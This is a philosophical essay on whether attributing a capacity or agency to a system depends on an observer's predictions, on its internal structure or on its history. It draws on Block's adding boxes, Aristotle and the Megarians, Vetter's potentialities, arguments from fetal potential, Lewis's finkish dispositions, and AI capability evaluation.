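# Whether attributing a capability or agency to a system depends on an observer's predictions or on the system's own structure

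## The question and the terms it uses

People often say that a thing can do something it is not doing. A glass on a shelf can break, a sleeping pianist can play, and a trained neural network can translate French while its file sits idle on a disk. Such statements attribute a capacity, and philosophers disagree about what makes them correct. Some say it depends on what an observer could predict about the thing, others on how the thing works inside, and others on how it came about. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of science and the philosophy of mind. It also matters in testing AI models, where developers and regulators have to judge what a model can do from a limited record of what it has done.

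Two sealed boxes each have a keypad that accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and a display that shows one number. An experimenter has keyed three hundred pairs into each box, and both have shown the right sum every time. One box looks up each pair in a stored table and displays the entry beside it. The other contains an adding circuit. Which of them can add?

The philosopher Ned Block describes the simplest circuit of this kind in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. It adds two single digits in binary notation, where two is written "10", by sending both digits to each of two gates. One gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, which gives the right-hand digit of the answer. The other outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which gives the left-hand digit, the carry. So 1 and 0 yield 01, while 1 and 1 yield 10. For longer numbers, an engineer chains together slightly larger units that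 each also take in the carry from the previous unit. Seven units can add any two numbers up to 99, while the table needs 10,000 entries, one for every pair. For ten-digit numbers, the circuit would need 34 units and the table would need 10²⁰ entries.

Three hundred correct sums do not settle whether both boxes can add. If the table has gaps, the experimenter will eventually find one by trying more pairs. But if the table is complete, no pair that the keypad accepts will distinguish the boxes, and anyone who still thinks that only one of them can add must rely on something other than the sums, such as what is inside the boxes or who made them and what for.

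### Words for what a system can do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "power", "ability", "capability", "tendency", "potentiality" and "capacity" among the words that philosophers have used for roughly the same thing. *Capacity* serves best as the general word because it covers anything a system can do or undergo, whether or not it is doing so now. A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass tends to break when it falls. A *manifestation* is the event in which a system exercises a capacity, such as the breaking of the glass, or the appearance of 85 on the display after someone keys in 47 and 38. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) connects these terms through a conditional sentence. In "if it is dropped, it will break", the if-clause gives the stimulus and the main clause gives the manifestation.

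A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in general, nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two objects can then differ only in what they might do, and the puzzle is what that difference consists in.

AI researchers use *capability* to mean a trained model's capacity to perform a task. A *latent capability* is one that a system has but has not yet displayed. Current papers differ on what "capability" means. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) equates it with "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol" and calls it clearly observable. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a property underlying the scores, whose level, compared with the difficulty of each task, explains and predicts where the system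 succeeds. It also calls this property "latent", but in the statistical sense that researchers infer it instead of measuring it directly, which applies even to a capability that a model displays every day.

The same question applies to agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, so asking whether a thermostat is an agent means asking whether it has that capacity.

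An *intrinsic property* of a thing is one that a perfect duplicate would share, whatever its surroundings. This test comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates the distinction with mass, which an object has purely because of how it is, and weight, which depends on how it interacts with the rest of the world. The circuit box's wiring is intrinsic, but its record of three hundred correct sums is not, since a newly built duplicate would have the same wiring and no record. If the capacity to add is intrinsic, the duplicate has it as a latent capability before anyone touches the keypad.

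### Three accounts of what makes an attribution correct

On the *predictive account*, an attribution is correct because of what an observer could predict about the system. For example, a box can add if treating it as an adder lets an observer correctly predict what it displays.

On the *structural account*, an attribution is correct because of how the system is organised inside. A box can add if its parts are related in the right way to one another and to the keypad and display.

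On the *historical account*, an attribution is correct because of what people built or trained the system to do, or what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. For example, a box can add if people built it to add.

Suppose again that the table is complete. On the predictive account, both boxes can then add numbers up to 99. The structural account may distinguish between them, depending on what kind of organisation its defender says adding requires, and somebody could reasonably count orderly lookup as enough. On the historical account, the answer depends on the past. The box is there for adding if a manufacturer filled the table so that the box would give sums, but not if a fault filled the memory with random numbers that happened to be right.

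None of these accounts was invented for the example. Abel and colleagues report that one common way to decide whether a system really has a goal is to ask how useful it is to understand the system in those terms, an approach they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This approach is closely related to the predictive account. Theories of belief and desire vary in a similar way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) arranges them by how much internal structure they require, from those that require little more than a suitable set of dispositions to those that require internal representations. It concludes that on almost all of them, AI systems built around language models can have beliefs and desires. The choice of account therefore does not always change the verdict, but the example of the two boxes is useful because it is a case where the choice can.

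The word "design" can refer to a system's structure, meaning the present arrangement of its parts, or to its history, meaning the plan and purpose that produced the arrangement. The claim that the circuit box can add because of its design can be read either way. In Dennett's "design stance", as Abel and colleagues summarise it, one studies how a system is designed in order to predict its operation or its purpose, and these two can differ. Block notes that a thing can be a mousetrap because somebody made it to be one, even if it catches mice badly. Conversely, if a freak accident in a scrapyard threw together a perfect duplicate of the circuit box, the duplicate would have the arrangement without the plan. Only the arrangement is intrinsic, so a claim that a capacity rests on "design" is ambiguous until its author says which meaning is intended.

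### Meaning, truth and evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: what the words "this box can add" mean, what fact about the world makes them true of a given box, and how anyone could find out whether they are true.

Block uses the example of water to separate the question of meaning from the question of fact. A speaker who knows no chemistry can define "water" as the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans. Finding out that water is H₂O takes empirical work. What counts as evidence that something is water is a third question, since most people recognise water by its look and taste. The same distinctions can apply to fragility. "Fragile" might mean something like "would break if struck", the bonds between the molecules might be what makes a particular glass fragile, and the evidence might be that the other five glasses in the set broke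 on the way home.

Some definitions treat these questions as one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't settle whether a lump of sugar that is never put into water is soluble. Carnap accepted this gap, but many others found it deeply problematic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Any definition that equates having a property with passing a test for it has a related problem. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects that such a definition makes the measuring instrument infallible, so it becomes absurd to ask whether something has the property but failed the test for an irrelevant reason. Yet people often ask this, and sensibly, for example about a circuit box that shows no sums because its battery is flat.

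*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* defines capability in nearly this way. It does so for a good reason, which is to avoid reading hidden intentions into outputs when nobody has a convincing theory of the mechanism. But under this definition, a capability that fails to appear under one protocol can only be a capability under some other protocol, so one can't say that the model had it all along and the test missed it.

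Separating the questions allows for mixed positions. A person can hold that prediction is the evidence for an attribution and structure is its truth-maker, the fact that makes it true. She keys in three hundred pairs, finds that her predictions hold, and grows confident that the box can add, which on this view is a fact about its insides. Block takes this position about the mind, treating performance as evidence for an underlying competence. He repeats the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that calling psychology a behavioural science is like calling physics the science of meter readings.

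Learning what systems can do by testing them does not show that capacities consist in test results, although this is a common argument for the predictive account. A structuralist would run the same tests. Similarly, learning what systems can do by examining their structure does not show that capacities consist in structure, because a defender of the predictive account can examine it too, to improve predictions.

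### Which prediction, and whose

The phrase "what an observer could predict" is imprecise. The predictive account needs predictions of what a system *would* do under stated conditions, such as that the circuit box would display 85 if someone keyed in 47 and 38. Predicting what the box will actually do isn't enough. If its owner has locked it in a cupboard for good, anyone can predict that it will do nothing, but that prediction has no bearing on whether it can add.

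Stated conditions can lie inside the system as well as outside it. Block uses this to distinguish a behavioural disposition from a behavioural capacity, using "capacity" in a narrower sense than the general one above. To a first approximation, a disposition is specified by conditionals that mention only inputs (given this input, that output), while the conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states (given this input and intact fuses, that output). The second form handles the flat battery case well. But it also brings some structure into an account that was supposed to do without it, and its defenders face a real difficulty in deciding how much structure the account can include.

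The question is also loose about the observer. Human observers are limited, sometimes badly. ELIZA, a short program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words and returning stock replies. Block, who refereed a public contest in Boston in 1991, reports that five of the ten judges mistook a version of it for a human being. The judges had little experience with computers, and most did not know how to ask a question that would expose the program. If the expectations of observers like these made an attribution correct, a system could lose a capacity just because its observers got better at judging it.

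The usual fix is to imagine an ideal predictor with unlimited time and knowledge, which would be right about what each box would display for every pair under every stated condition. This removes the problem of gullible observers. But if the ideal predictor predicts only displays, its predictions will be the same for the circuit box and the box with the complete table. Block gives a parallel case of two multiplying machines that both take in and give out decimal numbers. One converts them to binary, multiplies, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Their outputs match for every input, but he denies that they are computationally equivalent. He takes the point much further with an imaginary machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation of a given length.

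If the ideal predictor also forecasts events inside the boxes, it will tell them apart, but it will do so using the facts a structuralist cares about. The two accounts might then agree about every box anyone could build and still disagree about whether the box can add because an ideal predictor would expect sums from it, or whether the predictor would expect sums because of what is in the box.

### What a trained model is

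A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In *training*, a program runs the model on many examples, measures how far each result is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. A user gives a language model a text, the *prompt*. The model computes a score for every possible next fragment of text, a separate procedure picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The resulting text is the *output*. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data or rewards, which produces a model with different parameters.

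Anyone who tests a model has to decide what belongs to the model and what belongs to the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) identifies the system by features such as its architecture, parameters, version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. It assigns the settings, the tools supplied and the limits on computation to the *background conditions*. The battery of the circuit box would also belong there if the experimenter supplied it.

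Trained models differ from both boxes in how they are made. Engineers choose the form of the function and the examples, and training finds the parameters, so nobody writes out the table or draws the circuit. Anyone with the file can inspect the parameters, but there are often billions of them and no wiring diagram. It takes experiments to tell whether the model gets its sums from something like the table, something like the circuit, or a mixture of the two.

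## Potentiality: powers not in use and powers not yet acquired

It would be odd to conclude that the two boxes cannot add overnight just because nobody is keying anything into them, but some Greek philosophers argued for this kind of conclusion. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle attributes to the Megarians the thesis that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. The Megarians were a loose group of philosophers who came after Euclides of Megara, an associate of Socrates.

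### The Megarian thesis

To be a builder is to be able to build, so if the thesis is true, a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But people acquire a skill by learning it, and they lose it through forgetting, an accident or the passage of time. A builder who stops for lunch hasn't forgotten anything, and he can start again afterwards without lessons. Aristotle asks how he could have regained the skill.

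The thesis has similar consequences for the senses. A person is blind if she lacks sight when she would naturally have it. If people have sight only while they are seeing, they become blind many times a day, whenever they shut their eyes, and deaf whenever they hear nothing. Nothing would be hot, cold or sweet unless someone was perceiving it. Aristotle treats this as a return to Protagoras's view that things are for each person as they appear to that person, and he expects his readers to find it absurd.

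Aristotle's last argument against the Megarics concerns change. If a thing has a power only while using it, a man who is sitting cannot stand up. What cannot happen will not happen, so he will sit forever, and in general nothing will ever begin. *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* (Steinkrüger and Duncombe, 2024) notes that a follower of Parmenides, who denied that anything changes, might not find this result absurd.

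The argument about the builder doesn't have this weakness. Something about him persists through lunch and explains why he can start again without lessons. However, a Megarian can grant that training leaves a lasting trace and still deny that the trace is enough to make him able to build. Steinkrüger and Duncombe report that Nicolai Hartmann defended the Megarian thesis this way in 1938. Hartmann thought that the idle builder keeps his skill, but that building also requires a site, materials, workers, a contract and the decision to go ahead. He called it partial possibility when some of the necessary conditions hold, and total possibility when all of them do. Once they all hold, the building is under way, so in the total sense the builder can build only when he is building.

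Jonathan Beere gives a similar defence with a piece of wood at the bottom of the sea. It can't burn there because it is under water. On the beach it still can't burn because there is no fire, and when someone lights a fire, it can't burn because the fire is too far away. A Megarian can keep pointing to unmet conditions until the wood is alight.

Steinkrüger and Duncombe doubt that the Megarians believed the thesis at all, since most of them seem to have practised philosophy by setting puzzles for others. They reconstruct it as a paradox. Socrates says that he can move his hand now. But his hand is still, so if he moved it now, it would be both moving and not moving, which is impossible. The obvious reply is that this confuses "the hand is still, and it could be moving", which is consistent, with "the hand could be both still and moving", which is a contradiction. Steinkrüger and Duncombe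 don't think this solves the puzzle, because the Megarian and his opponent disagree about which background assumptions allow the step from one sentence to the other. Someone who supposes that the hand moves has to drop the fact that it is still while keeping most of the other facts, and needs a reason for dropping that one.

### Forecasts and conditional predictions

A predictive account has the same problem as the Megarians' view if its predictions concern only what will actually happen. Suppose that a thing can do something if and only if an ideal predictor would forecast that it will do it. The ideal predictor makes no mistakes, so it forecasts an event exactly when the event will happen. A thing can therefore do only what it does at some time, and the only latent capabilities are those that will eventually appear. If a wine glass stands on a shelf for ten years and then melts in a fire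 without ever having broken, the predictor never forecasts that it will break, so on this account the glass could never break.

This view is milder than the Megarian thesis, since the builder keeps his skill over lunch if he is going to build in the afternoon. It is close to the view of Diodorus Cronus, a later philosopher in the Megarian tradition, who held that the possible is what is or will be. But it has the strange result that the builder loses the ability to build when he lays the last brick of his life, even if he lives another twenty years with his hands and memory unchanged. A perfect duplicate of him who happens to take one more job keeps the ability until that job is done.

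Replacing yes-or-no forecasts with probabilities doesn't help much. An observer who doesn't know what will happen to the glass might give it a one-in-five chance of breaking this year. If she learned that its owner keeps it in a padded safe, she would lower the figure to almost zero, but the glass would be just as fragile. And if the world is deterministic, an ideal predictor would assign only probabilities of 0 and 1, so the earlier argument about the wine glass still applies.

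As with the box locked in a cupboard, we can solve this problem by asking what the thing *would* do under stated conditions. The glass would have broken if dropped, although nobody ever dropped it. This also works for Aristotle's cases. The builder at lunch would build if he had bricks and decided to start, the sleeper would see if she woke and opened her eyes in daylight, and the sitting man would stand if he chose to.

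Someone still has to choose the conditions. If they include everything the performance requires, only a builder who is already building meets them, and this is Hartmann's total possibility again. If they can include anything at all, too many people can build, because an apprentice on his first day would also build a house if somebody trained him for three years. A useful conditional therefore varies the surroundings and holds something about the thing itself constant, though there are still hard cases, such as a fragile glass in packing that would stop it from breaking if someone dropped it. So conditionals can account for capacities that nobody exercises, but only by relying on a distinction that the forecasts themselves don't supply, between giving a thing an opportunity and giving it a new power.

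### Able to learn and able to do

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle uses the example of grammar to distinguish two kinds of potentiality. Any human being is "a knower" in one sense because "his kind or matter is such and such", meaning that human beings are the kind of creature that can know things. A man who has learned grammar is a knower in a second sense, even when he isn't thinking about it, because he can use his knowledge whenever he likes, as long as nothing outside him prevents it. Someone who is actually reading the letter A in front of him is a knower in the fullest sense.

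Philosophers often call the first man's condition *first potentiality* and the second man's *second potentiality*. The sleeping pianist has the second kind. Earlier in *De Anima* (the work's Latin title), Aristotle compares sleep to having knowledge without using it.

The two steps also differ. Aristotle says we shouldn't use "teaching" for what takes someone from having knowledge to using it. He is less sure how to describe learning. He says that either the learner isn't acted upon at all, or there are two kinds of alteration, one that replaces a quality with its opposite and another that develops something already in the learner. His uncertainty is reasonable, because a teacher supplies much that the pupil lacked, but can do so only because the pupil, unlike a stone, is able to learn.

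A sleeping pianist and a sleeping accountant who has never touched a piano are alike in that neither is playing, but conditional predictions can separate them. The pianist would play soon after waking at a piano, while the accountant would play only after years of lessons. The difference that matters is whether the person already has the skill, not how long the observer would have to wait. To tell whether a condition gives someone a skill or only an occasion to use it, an observer has to know what the condition changes inside the person. Sometimes this is unclear even in principle. A pianist who has not played for ten years may need a week at the keyboard, and it is hard to say whether that week restores an ability or uncovers one she never lost.

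In the seventh chapter of the same book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle asks when one thing is already potentially another. He doubts that earth is potentially a human being, because it would first have to become seed. Perhaps even seed isn't enough, because it must enter something else and change there. It is potentially a human being only once it will become one through its own principle of change if nothing outside hinders it. Similarly, earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first turn into bronze. For things that people make, the test is whether the material is ready. Bricks and timber are potentially a house when a builder who wants to build one doesn't first have to add, remove or alter anything in them.

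The test for whether a natural thing is potentially a human being includes a conditional prediction, that it will become one if nothing hinders it. But the test also requires that it do so through a principle of its own. Without that requirement, earth would also pass, given a long enough series of favourable events.

### Potentialities of potentialities

Barbara Vetter accepts long chains of potentialities more readily than Aristotle does. *Potentiality and Possibility* (Vetter 2010) sets out her theory, which she later developed in *Potentiality* (2015). The possibility of rain in Oslo tomorrow is a fact about how the world could turn out, whereas Anna's ability to read English is first of all a fact about Anna. Vetter uses "potentiality" for the second sort of fact and describes potentialities as "possibilities rooted in objects". She doesn't define potentiality in simpler terms, but uses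 it to explain possibility. On her account, something is possible just in case some object or objects, at some time, have a potentiality for it, either directly or through a chain of further potentialities.

Unlike most philosophers, Vetter leaves the stimulus out of her account of dispositions. She treats fragility as a potentiality to break, which things have to different degrees. A champagne glass has more of it than a tumbler, and even a diamond has a little. People call something fragile when it has enough of this potentiality for the context of the conversation. The same glass can therefore count as fragile in one context and not in another, without becoming any more or less breakable.

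Nathan Wildman argues in *Potential problems* (2020) that the idea of degrees of potentiality is unclear, and Vetter grants that degrees are hard to assign outside the standard examples. A glass is clearly more fragile than a diamond, but it is much less obvious how to compare an acorn's potentiality to become an oak with a student's potentiality to become a doctor.

Potentialities also needn't be intrinsic. A key can open a particular door, but it loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. George Molnar held that all powers are intrinsic, and Vetter imagines him replying that the key only has the power to open doors with a lock of a certain shape, and that this door happens to have such a lock. She accepts this but adds that the key and the door together have a *joint potentiality* for the key to open the door, which depends only on what the two of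 them are like. Because the key shares in this joint potentiality, it has an *extrinsic potentiality* to open the door. Vetter thinks the remaining disagreement is about how many properties to admit, which seems right.

*Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality* (Pickup, 2016), a summary of the relevant chapter of Vetter's book, gives the example of a boron rod and a pile of uranium, which jointly have a potentiality to undergo a chain reaction. Because boron absorbs neutrons, they have this potentiality to a lower degree than the uranium has alone. Such cases show that a capacity can depend on things outside its owner without depending on an observer. Similarly, a key loses its power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, regardless of what anyone expects the key to do.

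Vetter can't play the violin, but unlike her desk, she can learn to. She calls this an *iterated potentiality*, a potentiality to have a potentiality. On her definition, a thing has a one-step potentiality for an outcome if it has a potentiality to be such that the outcome occurs. It has an (n + 1)-step potentiality for the outcome if it has a potentiality to be such that something has an n-step potentiality for it. Someone who could learn the violin thus has a two-step potentiality to play. In the book's terms, as Pickup reports them, becoming able to play is the *immediate manifestation* of this potentiality, and playing is its *ultimate manifestation*.

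An iterated potentiality can have any number of steps, and the thing at the end of the chain need not be the thing at the beginning. A red dye has a three-step potentiality for a piece of cloth to look red to normal observers, though the dye may no longer exist by the time anyone looks at the cloth. Vetter also supposes that nothing now has a potentiality to be a sentient robot. Some things may still have an iterated potentiality for there to be sentient robots, because someone may be able to build a thing that could become one.

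Objects have many more iterated potentialities than one-step potentialities. This makes "it has the potential to do that" a weak claim until the speaker says how many steps are involved and what would have to happen at each. The ambiguity matters whenever something needs training before it can perform, whether through violin lessons or the fine-tuning of a language model. It can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Two people who agree that the accountant would need years of lessons may still argue about whether he "has the potential" to play, because one means two steps and the other means one.

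Vetter's theory treats potentialities as properties of objects, but it isn't a fully structural account, because she takes potentiality as basic and doesn't say that it consists in how an object's parts fit together. A structuralist could accept everything she says about joint, extrinsic and iterated potentialities and still ask which feature of Vetter, lacking in her desk, makes her able to learn the violin.

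### Potential persons

Most of the arguments about potential outside metaphysics concern human embryos and fetuses. Philosophers in this debate use "person" for a being that can be rational, self-conscious, autonomous and a moral agent, whatever its species. Manninen (2007), in *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential*, sets out the standard argument, which has three premises: (1) all innocent persons have a right to life; (2) since they do, all potential innocent persons have one too; and (3) the human fetus is a potential innocent person. The argument concludes that the fetus has a right to life. Critics mostly attack the second premise, but the third depends on what makes something a potential person, and people who use the argument don't all mean the same thing by "potential person".

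Singer and Dawson (1990), in *IVF technology and the argument from potential*, a chapter first published as an article in 1988, ask whether an embryo in a laboratory dish has the same potential as one in the uterus. They argue that in natural reproduction the embryo has a prospect of reaching its potential as long as nobody stops it, but that after in vitro fertilisation (IVF) it can't develop into a person unless somebody deliberately acts. Singer (1997), in *La tecnología de la fecundación in vitro y el argumento del potencial*, a Spanish version of the article, says that a laboratory embryo follows no "natural course", and connects potential with possibility.

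If potential depends on how likely a future person is, it is hard to draw a sharp line at fertilisation. Singer gives the example of a laboratory that fertilises 80 per cent of its eggs and finds that 10 per cent of the embryos it transfers lead to a child. An embryo then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a child, while an egg and the sperm just added to it have an 8 per cent chance of producing one (0.8 × 0.1). Anyone who thinks that a 10 per cent chance gives the embryo a right to life has to explain why an 8 per cent chance gives the egg and sperm no such right.

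But likelihood has the same fault as forecasts did in the case of the glass in the padded safe. Suppose a clinic's freezer holds two identical embryos. One couple has booked a transfer for Tuesday, and the other has asked the clinic to discard their embryo. The first embryo has about a 10 per cent chance and the second has none. If potential is likelihood, the couples could swap these figures, and so the embryos' potential, by changing their minds, without any change in the embryos. A critic of the argument from potential may gladly accept this, since potential of that kind looks like a poor basis for a right to life. Defenders of the argument would reply that they never meant likelihood.

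Manninen points out that if potential were mere possibility, a kitten would be a potential fur coat. She follows the philosopher Stephen Buckle, who holds that a thing's potential is a power it has "in virtue of its specific constitution". In *Arguing from potential*, Buckle (1990) explains that when the argument appeals to the normal course of events, "normal" refers to how biological processes work when they function properly in a suitable environment, not to how often an outcome occurs. An acorn can therefore be a potential oak even though very few acorns become oaks. Public Discourse, an opinion journal, reports a similar contrast from the philosopher David Oderberg. The butter, eggs, flour and sugar in a kitchen might become a cake, but nobody would normally say that they have the potential to develop into one as an acorn develops into an oak.

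Stone (1987), in *Why Potentiality Matters*, makes this idea more exact. A fetus is a potential adult human being if, should it grow normally, there will be an adult human animal *that was once the fetus*. It must survive as that adult, not just produce one. The creature's *nature*, an inner principle that it has from its beginning, primarily determines its path to the adult stage. In higher animals, Stone identifies this nature with the creature's genetic constitution, its own instance of a genetic code. A sperm and an egg that have not yet joined don't have one between them, however likely they are to meet, which answers the question about the 8 per cent.

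It also excludes the newly fertilised egg, which many defenders of the argument want to include. The egg ceases to exist when it divides, because "one cannot be two", so it doesn't have what Stone calls *strong potentiality* either. The first organism to have it appears after the first division, about twenty-four hours after conception.

The difference between an infant's nature and its likely future is clearest in Stone's remarks on infants with a genetic defect that will stop them from growing up. If the defect only blocks the operation of a complete genetic constitution, the infant has strong potentiality. It also has strong potentiality if something is missing, such as what it needs to develop a liver, but doctors could supply it and leave the infant's own constitution as the main cause of its development. If too much is missing for that, the infant lacks strong potentiality, and Stone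 allows that there may be borderline cases. If no treatment is available, none of these infants will reach adulthood, so an observer who only forecast their futures would find no difference between them.

Even on this reading, the embryo's development doesn't depend on its constitution alone. The Prindle Institute's *Potential Lives Can Matter, but Only Through Actual Lives (Pt. II)* objects that an embryo needs another person's body for nine months, and that calling it a potential life "in itself" treats that person as a passive container. In Vetter's terms, an embryo and a particular woman have a joint potentiality for the embryo to develop, so the embryo's potentiality to develop in *her* body is extrinsic, like a key's power to open one particular door. A defender can reply that the embryo also has an intrinsic potentiality to develop in some suitable body, whether or not one is available,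 just as a key in a drawer could still open a lock of the right shape. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that an embryo awaiting disposal has exactly as much potential as one awaiting transfer.

None of this shows that potential gives anyone a right to life. Singer objected, when Charles was still Prince of Wales, that Charles was the potential king of England but did not have the rights of a king. Manninen replies that a potential king lacks those rights because a person has to be king to have them. The dispute is about whether one has to be an actual person to have a right to life. Neither Singer's example nor Manninen's reply settles that, as she recognises, and she goes on to look for cases in which potential does ground a right. For example, she thinks healthy people have a right to health insurance because they may fall ill. But a healthy person already has interests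 that illness would damage, whereas Singer denies that a fetus has an interest in continuing to exist.

Michael Tooley's argument in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972) is harder to answer, because it directly concerns the right to life. He imagines a chemical that, if injected into a kitten's brain, would make it grow into a cat with the mental abilities of an adult human. Tooley says it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection from an ordinary kitten. He then adds a principle of moral symmetry. If a process has only one morally significant result, stopping it before that result occurs is no worse than not starting it, provided the motives are the same and stopping it takes little effort. So it is not seriously wrong to prevent an injected kitten from developing a humanlike mind, even by killing it. Like a fetus, the injected kitten will become a person if nobody interferes.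 Tooley concludes that if this doesn't give the kitten a right to life, it doesn't give the fetus one either.

Many critics reject the symmetry principle because they think killing is worse than failing to help. For them, it can be permissible to withhold the injection but wrong to kill a kitten that has received it. One can also argue from the distinction between levels that the two kittens differ before anyone acts, because the ordinary kitten has, at most, a potentiality to acquire the potentiality that the injected kitten already has. Tooley can accept this, since his principle is meant to show that the extra step makes no moral difference.

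Stone's definition suggests another reply. The injected kitten is on its way to personhood because of the chemical, not because of a nature it has had from the beginning, so it lacks strong potentiality and its case has no bearing on a fetus that has it. But this reply relies too heavily on timing. If the chemical works by rewriting genes, and a second kitten has had the rewritten genes since conception, the two could be perfect duplicates at eight weeks old, with the same cells and the same future. Stone counts genetic change among the influences from outside a creature's genetic constitution, so only the second kitten would develop by its own nature. The kittens would then differ only in their pasts, and a potential that was supposed to rest on a thing's constitution would depend partly on its history.

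## Dispositions and abilities as conditional claims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine thought that conditionals could define dispositions. On this view, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the general form the *simple conditional analysis*. It holds that x has, at time t, the disposition to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

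The analysis claims that anything with the disposition would respond to the stimulus, and that anything that would respond to the stimulus has the disposition. If both claims were true, the predictive account would be well supported, because anyone who knew what a thing would do when tested would know everything about its dispositions.

### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994, after it had circulated among philosophers for years. In his example, a live wire is one that is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to an *electro-fink*, a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The dead wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so it satisfies the conditional without having the disposition. On its reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire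 go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so that wire has the disposition but would not conduct. Satisfying the conditional is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for having the disposition.

Lewis makes the reverse cycle work with an ordinary device by choosing a response that takes time, such as delivering enough current to electrocute somebody. A fast circuit breaker can stop that response partway through. This choice avoids two problems with timing. If the response were any flow of current, a device that took a moment to react would let some current through, and the wire would have responded after all. A device that reacted instantly would seem to need a kind of causation that doesn't occur in the ordinary world.

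A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. A wine glass in tight packing is still fragile, although it would survive a blow, and the blow doesn't change the bonds between its molecules. Like the live wire on the reverse cycle, the glass has the disposition even though the conditional "if struck, it would break" is false.

A *mimic* brings about the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. In an example Lewis credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and if the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, he comes and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if struck, but it doesn't seem fragile. If it isn't, the conditional is true and the disposition is missing, as with the dead wire on the electro-fink. Lewis isn't sure whether calling the dish fragile would be false or only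 misleading.

These cases are a problem for any account based only on predicted results. Suppose an observer knows exactly what each wire would do if touched. She expects current from both an ordinary live wire and the dead wire on the electro-fink, so she can't tell from her predictions which one is live. She can tell them apart if she also knows what would make the current flow, but then she is relying on causes as well as results.

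Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by accepting its implications. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is instead disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, and the conditional for that disposition is true. They also count the wire on the electro-fink as live. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, agrees that the standard counterexamples fail but offers others that he thinks succeed.

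Lewis's 1997 paper had already given a counterexample to this defence. A sorcerer takes a liking to one glass from a production line and resolves to cast a spell that will stop it from breaking if anything ever strikes it, but he does nothing to it before then. The glass is a perfect duplicate of the others from the line, which are certainly fragile. If duplicates have the same dispositions, this one is fragile too, although it would not break if struck. Lewis admits that the simple analysis has some appeal, and that the case only shows that it conflicts with another appealing principle, that dispositions are intrinsic. He finds the principle more convincing. This seems right for fragility, since people pack glasses to protect them but still treat them as fragile when unpacking them.

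On a more cautious analysis, a fragile thing is one that would break if struck *under standard conditions*, with no sorcerers, packing or electro-finks. It is hard to specify these conditions without making the analysis trivial. If they exclude whatever would stop the thing from breaking, the analysis requires only that the thing would break if struck and not stopped from breaking, which is as true of a steel bar as of a glass.

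### Lewis's repair

When a blow breaks a glass, some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, helps cause the breaking. Lewis calls this property the *causal basis* of the glass's disposition to break, and he includes it in the analysis. In his version, slightly simplified, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

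The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, even though the spell would remove its molecular structure if something struck it. The glass has a suitable structure, and if it kept that structure when struck, the blow and the structure would together cause it to break. The dead wire on the electro-fink counts as dead because it has no property that would help to cause a current unless the device supplies one.

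The analysis must require B to help cause the response. Otherwise the dead wire's red colour would qualify as B, since the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it and it stayed red. Lewis also requires B to be everything that the thing's intrinsic properties contribute to the cause. Without this requirement, a glass with only half the intrinsic properties needed to break would count as fragile if it would gain the other half when struck.

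A fragile thing cannot be defined simply as one that would break if struck while its intrinsic character stayed the same. A glass that stayed the same in this way could not bend, vibrate or develop cracks, so it would not break. Lewis remarks that such a glass would astonish a sufficiently knowledgeable observer.

With this repair, he concedes a good deal to the structural account. A true conditional is no longer enough, because something inside the thing must also help cause the response. Two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions, whatever an observer expects of them.

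But Lewis doesn't specify what kind of property B has to be. A glass and a china cup can both be fragile even if their causal bases differ. Lewis stays neutral between David Armstrong, who identifies a disposition with its causal basis, and Elizabeth Prior, who identifies it with the further property of having some suitable basis. On his analysis, both boxes from the first section have the disposition to display the right sum, because a complete table in memory can serve as a causal basis, as an adding circuit can. A structuralist who thinks only the circuit box can add needs a further argument about which bases count.

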